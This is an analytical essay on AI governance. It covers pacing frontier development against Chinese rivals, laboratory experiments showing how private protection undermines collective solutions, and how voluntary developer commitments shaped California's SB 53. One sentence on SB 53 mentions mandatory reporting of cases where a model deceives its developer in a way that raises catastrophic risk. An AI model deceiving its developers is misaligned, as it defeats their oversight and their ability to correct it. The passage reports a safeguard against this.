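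Advocates of pacing reply that the United States has some time to spare. The Algorithmic Bridge post argues that China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to protect the lead with restrictions on chip exports, better defences against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a new model on another model's answers).

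The lead over Chinese developers limits how long the slowdown can last. In tests of cyber capabilities, the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, so a year's pause could use up the whole lead unless export controls also slowed Chinese developers. But even a limited delay may be valuable. In Gan's model, a common rule that can add at most 12 months of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

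A lead might also make a rival less reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if the two states are only moderately hostile or if the trailing state isn't very capable. The United States and China may not meet either condition for long, and in the race experiment, people who were behind took more risks.

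Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If both governments believed that a race was likely enough to end badly for them, each could gain from pacing without trusting the other's motives. Each would still need to notice quickly if the other sped up. The two countries have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but neither government can learn from it what the other's unreleased models can do.

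## How private protection affects support for collective solutions

People who have already paid for their own protection gain less from a law or treaty on AI, so they may be less willing to vote for it or help pay for it. Researchers have tested part of this idea by giving small groups a problem that members can solve together or separately.

### Four people and two ways to stay safe

*Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) compares the choice between private and collective protection to a village choosing between one shared dam against a flood and a separate dam around each house.

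In the laboratory, each member of a group of four received 10 points a round for ten rounds. In every round, members could put points into a shared pool, put them into a private pool or keep them, and afterwards they saw what the others had done. The shared target was 160 points, or 40 per person, and the private target varied from 40 to 80. Members kept their remaining points if the group reached the shared target or if they reached their own private one, and otherwise lost them all.

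With a private target of 60, the possible results include these:

| What the four members do | What they keep |
|---|---|
| All pay 40 into the shared pool | 60 each |
| One pays nothing and the other three cover the cost | 100 for the one, about 47 for the others |
| One goes alone and the other three share the cost | 40 for the one, about 47 for the others |
| Two go alone and the other two share the cost | 40 for those who go alone, 20 for the others |
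| All go alone | 40 each |
| Nobody reaches a target | 0 |

If one member goes alone, the other three still do better by sharing, but if two go alone, the remaining two would have done better to go alone as well. A member who expects two others to go alone therefore has good reason to do the same, even though all four would be better off sharing.

When private protection cost twice a fair share of the collective solution, 80% of members solved the problem together. When the two cost the same, 99% went alone, which made sense because sharing would have saved nothing and might have failed. On average, groups switched to the shared pool only when going alone cost over 1.7 times as much. (The 100 firms faced a ratio of 2, since a private defence cost each of them twice its share of the safeguard.)

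Groups wasted the most points at intermediate ratios, where the shared solution was cheaper but some members still protected themselves individually. Averaged over all the ratios, a group could have saved 45 of its 400 points by agreeing on the shared solution.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain why some members went alone. After the game, participants divided money between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave the stranger more had put slightly more into the shared pool, but generosity didn't predict how much anyone put into a private pool. In the table, a member who goes alone while the others share ends up with less than they do. Gross and De Dreu could not tell whether members who went alone distrusted the others, feared that the shared solution would fail or preferred to be independent.

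In a second experiment, members could give up one point after each round to take three from someone else. In ordinary public-goods experiments, this option often increases contributions. Here it made groups more likely to solve the problem together, but it left them worse off overall and didn't reduce free riding. Members who gave more than their share mostly punished those who went alone, who then retaliated.

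### When only some members can afford to go alone

In the first experiments, everyone had the same number of points. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) gave 50 groups of four a similar problem in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*. In half of the groups, two members had 120 points a round and the other two had 60, while in the rest everyone had 90. The shared solution required 180 points, and each round counted separately.

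When there was no private option, groups solved the problem together 78% of the time, and an unequal distribution of points made no significant difference. Cooperation declined as private protection became cheaper. At a price of 45, none of the groups with equal points reached the shared target, and 93% of their members protected themselves. Some groups with unequal points (26%) still reached the target at that price.

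The prices had very different consequences for richer and poorer members:

| Price of private protection | What a richer buyer keeps | What a poorer buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 45 | Can't afford it |
| 65 | 55 | Can't afford it |
| 55 | 65 | 5 |
| 45 | 75 | 15 |

If all four instead paid half of their points into the shared pool, the richer members would keep 60 each and the poorer members 30 each. Everyone does better by sharing when private protection costs 75 or 65 points, but the richer members do better alone when it costs 55 or 45. If both of them leave, the poorer two have only 120 points between them, too few to reach the shared target.

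Richer members often contributed nothing to the shared pool, while poorer members put in most of their points and ran the highest risk of losing everything. The gap between rich and poor widened as private protection became cheaper. When only the richer members could afford private protection, they tended to choose it after the poorer members had contributed less, and the poorer members responded by contributing more. Gross and colleagues suggest that the richer members used private protection to pressure the others.

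Richer members who cared more about strangers' welfare contributed more, so poorer members' earnings depended partly on who else was in their group.

After each set of ten rounds, members voted on whether to let an outsider decide for all four. In the unequal groups, 51% of the poorer members and 37% of the richer ones voted for this. A majority required three votes, so the two poorer members needed the support of a richer one, and the proposal passed only 30% of the time. The outsiders would have chosen the shared solution more often than the groups did and narrowed the gap between rich and poor.

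The vote is a closer measure of support for a binding decision than the contributions are. But richer members also had more to lose from an outsider who favoured equality, so they might have voted against one even if they couldn't have bought private protection. The vote therefore doesn't show that private protection caused their opposition.

### How experience of trust changes the choice

If people choose private protection partly because they expect others to drop out of a collective solution, trust should make them more willing to join one. *The effect of trusting contexts in social dilemmas* (Lo Iacono, Sonmez and Fairbrother, 2024) tested this online with 371 Americans in 70 groups. Participants first played 15 rounds of a game in which one player could entrust money to another, who could return some of it or keep it all. Each group played with randomly assigned payoffs that either encouraged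 or discouraged trust. Players trusted their partners 72% of the time when the payoffs encouraged trust and 40% of the time when they discouraged it.

The same groups then played Gross and De Dreu's game, in which private protection cost 1.5 times a fair share of the collective solution. High-trust and low-trust groups behaved much alike for two rounds, but from the third round on, members of low-trust groups put more into their private pools. High-trust groups were 34 percentage points more likely to reach the shared target and wasted 57 fewer of the 600 points each group of six received. Lo Iacono and colleagues had expected more free riding in the high-trust groups, where there was more to exploit, but found no difference.

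They suggest that governments should take existing trust into account. In a low-trust community, for example, subsidising electric cars might work better than expanding public transport, even if public transport would be more efficient with enough support. This is a reasonable argument for individual measures, because a shared solution that falls short of its target can waste everything people contributed to it. But the evidence comes from an online game, which is very different from transport policy.

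The effect of trust also didn't extend to support for real environmental policies. In a questionnaire after the game, participants from high-trust groups were not significantly more supportive of these policies than those from low-trust groups. People's willingness to pay into a shared pool may therefore be a poor guide to the laws they would support.

### What the experiments leave out

The stakes in these experiments were small. The 100 points each participant received in a game were worth €8 in Gross and De Dreu's experiments and $10 in Lo Iacono and colleagues'. A hospital or a bank deciding how to protect itself has far more to lose and more time to negotiate with others.

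Contributions to the shared pool in these experiments were voluntary. If the village paid for its dam through a tax, nobody would have to worry about neighbours not contributing, so someone who would build a private dam when contributions are voluntary might still vote for the tax. The experiments are therefore better evidence that private options weaken voluntary cooperation than that they weaken support for compulsory rules.

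The private option also gave complete protection to any member who reached the private target, whatever the others did. Private measures can't do this for many AI risks. A hospital with excellent security can still lose its power supply or have to cope with an epidemic. If private protection in the first table failed half of the time, going alone would be worth an average of 20 points instead of 40, and the last two members sharing the cost would do just as well by continuing to share it. When private protection is incomplete, its buyers still have a reason to support a collective solution, provided they know how incomplete it is.

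### Leaving, complaining and shopping

The economist Albert Hirschman described a political version of the problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied customers or citizens can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit weakens voice if the first people to leave would have complained most effectively. When the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the public school loses its most demanding critics. But the threat of leaving can also make an organisation take complaints more seriously.

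In *Shopping Our Way to Safety*, the sociologist Andrew Szasz applies a similar idea to pollution. Within a few decades, bottled water, water filters and organic food went from niche products to mass-market goods. Szasz argues that Americans bought these products instead of demanding regulation. He calls this an inverted quarantine because it isolates healthy people from a danger too widespread to contain, rather than isolating the source of the danger.

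*Shop Till You Drop?*, Jeremy Lott's critical review in The New Atlantis, describes one of Szasz's early examples. In 1961, President Kennedy announced a public programme of fallout shelters. Alarmed families began buying shelters for their gardens. The government then drafted a pamphlet that included advice on building shelters or escaping by boat. John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist serving as ambassador to India, objected that few car workers owned a cabin cruiser and called the pamphlet "a design for saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats". Gross and colleagues later found, similarly, that private protection can leave poorer people unprotected.

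Lott accepts that shopping has partly replaced activism but gives two examples that count against Szasz. One comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when chemicals known as CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, which blocks harmful radiation from the sun. Health campaigns told people to wear sunscreen, but governments still restricted CFCs. Sunscreen couldn't protect the food chains that scientists were worried about, so people who used it still had reason to want the restrictions.

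His other example is the American city. When families moved to the suburbs to escape crime and high taxes, those who stayed behind were worse off at first. Most big cities later improved, and Lott thinks this was partly because they learned that residents might leave. Hirschman's theory allows for that outcome too. But cities may have improved for many other reasons, and the people who suffered in the meantime were mostly those who couldn't afford to move.

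### Companies that regulate themselves to avoid regulation

Companies can also reduce demand for a law by voluntarily doing some of what it would require. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, consumers have to pay to organise a political campaign, so a company can deter one by cutting pollution enough that the remaining benefit of a law wouldn't justify the expense.

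Suppose a law would cut pollution by an amount worth €10 million to a town's residents, and campaigning for it would cost them €4 million. If the factories voluntarily make a cut worth €6 million, the law would add only €4 million more, so the residents no longer gain by campaigning. They are as well off as if they had campaigned and won, because they save the cost of the campaign. The factories are better off because they avoid the rest of the cut.

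Pre-emption of this kind need not harm the public, but it depends on a credible threat. If campaigning cost €9 million, a voluntary cut worth €1 million would be enough to prevent it. Campaigning is also a public good for the residents, so they may fail to organise even when the law would be well worth the effort, and the factories then need not offer anything. If the factories make a voluntary cut and the campaigners disband, the factories can reverse it more easily than they could repeal a law.

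Maxwell and colleagues also found that US companies released fewer toxic chemicals as membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, grew. This supports the theory, but larger conservation groups can also put pressure on companies in other ways. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons for companies to cut pollution voluntarily, including avoiding boycotts, future liability and inspections. They also mention a motive that favors regulation, since a company that has already reduced its pollution may want stricter standards to raise its competitors' costs.

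A voluntary agreement may also exist because a law was never possible. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models agreements in which a government offers companies publicity and some technical help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a cheaper way to avoid inefficient regulation. In Lyon's model, governments can also use weak agreements when political opposition has ruled out an environmental tax. These agreements achieve little, but they don't prevent a tax that would otherwise have passed.

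### Whether developers' proposals could prevent AI laws

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, suspects a similar motive behind AI developers' proposals. In a Project Syndicate column, she writes that Amodei's plan for pacing frontier AI development could be an attempt to pre-empt regulation as pressure for it grows in Congress and among the public. She asks who would choose the outside evaluators and objects to letting an industry-run body set safety standards, arguing that companies that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

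Plans for a standards body are older than Amodei's essay. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing it. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees US brokerage firms under government supervision. Ramos thinks AI companies would have too much influence over such a body's finances and organisation.

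Ramos accepts the slowdown but wants governments to call for it themselves and to use the time to hire experts and create an independent regulator. A recent US executive order asks developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. She points out that testing a model that quickly would require a lot of expertise within government.

Some politicians treat voluntary promises as an alternative to law. Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress were proposing mandatory safeguards. When President Trump signed the White House Accord, he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". But he had rejected AI regulation about two weeks earlier, so the accord can't have caused his opposition and at most made it easier to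 defend.

The developers' lobbying is evidence against the simplest version of Ramos's suspicion. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to accept outside evaluators, and Amodei proposed legislation in his second essay. A company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to ask for it, but it might support a mild law hoping to avoid a strict one.

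Other critics think the developers want a law that suits them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, notes that the White House Accord asks for less than its signatories had publicly demanded. Large developers already have the safety teams and board committees that the accord describes. If Congress later copied the accord into law, smaller competitors would have to pay for similar teams and committees, while the signatories would have to change very little.

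These arguments show what developers could gain, but not what they intend. The public's protection depends more on what a proposal contains and who can enforce it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can find a model's faults but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants agreed measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. Developers can invite evaluators without a law, but someone must be able to enforce a duty to act on the findings.

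### How voluntary practice became law in California

Voluntary practice can also become the template for a law, as it did with California's SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended an approach of "trust, but verify". By then, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily committed to test their models and adopt safety protocols. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, says SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that September.

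Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before he did. It said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting on each new model. It argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A law that requires only what companies already do can still be useful, because it stops them from dropping those practices later to compete.

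Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise describes much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies already claim to do. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks mainly its reputation, but under SB 53 it can also be fined. The law also created a new duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It also protects employees who reveal serious dangers.

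It is harder to say whether the voluntary commitments helped the law pass. Before the governor's decision, the law firm Fisher Phillips reported in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* that analysts gave SB 53 a better chance than its predecessor because it required disclosure instead of specific engineering measures. Developers' existing practices probably made disclosure easier to accept. But the switch to disclosure also made the law less demanding, and nobody can know what California would have passed if developers had promised nothing.

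The federal government has also followed voluntary promises with official action. In July 2023, President Biden obtained safety pledges from many of the companies that later signed Trump's accord. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, as saying the administration knew they wouldn't be enough and so followed them with an executive order. The order created the testing institute now known as CAISI. Trump overrode the order after he took office, which he could not have done to an act of Congress.

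The White House Accord would need more work before it could become law. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States examines the accord's wording. The committee's own agreements with companies have to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, so it would be hard to prove that any of them had broken it.

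A law based on voluntary practice can still leave important decisions to the companies. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) acknowledges that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 didn't prevent this, because it lets developers decide most of what their safety plans contain.
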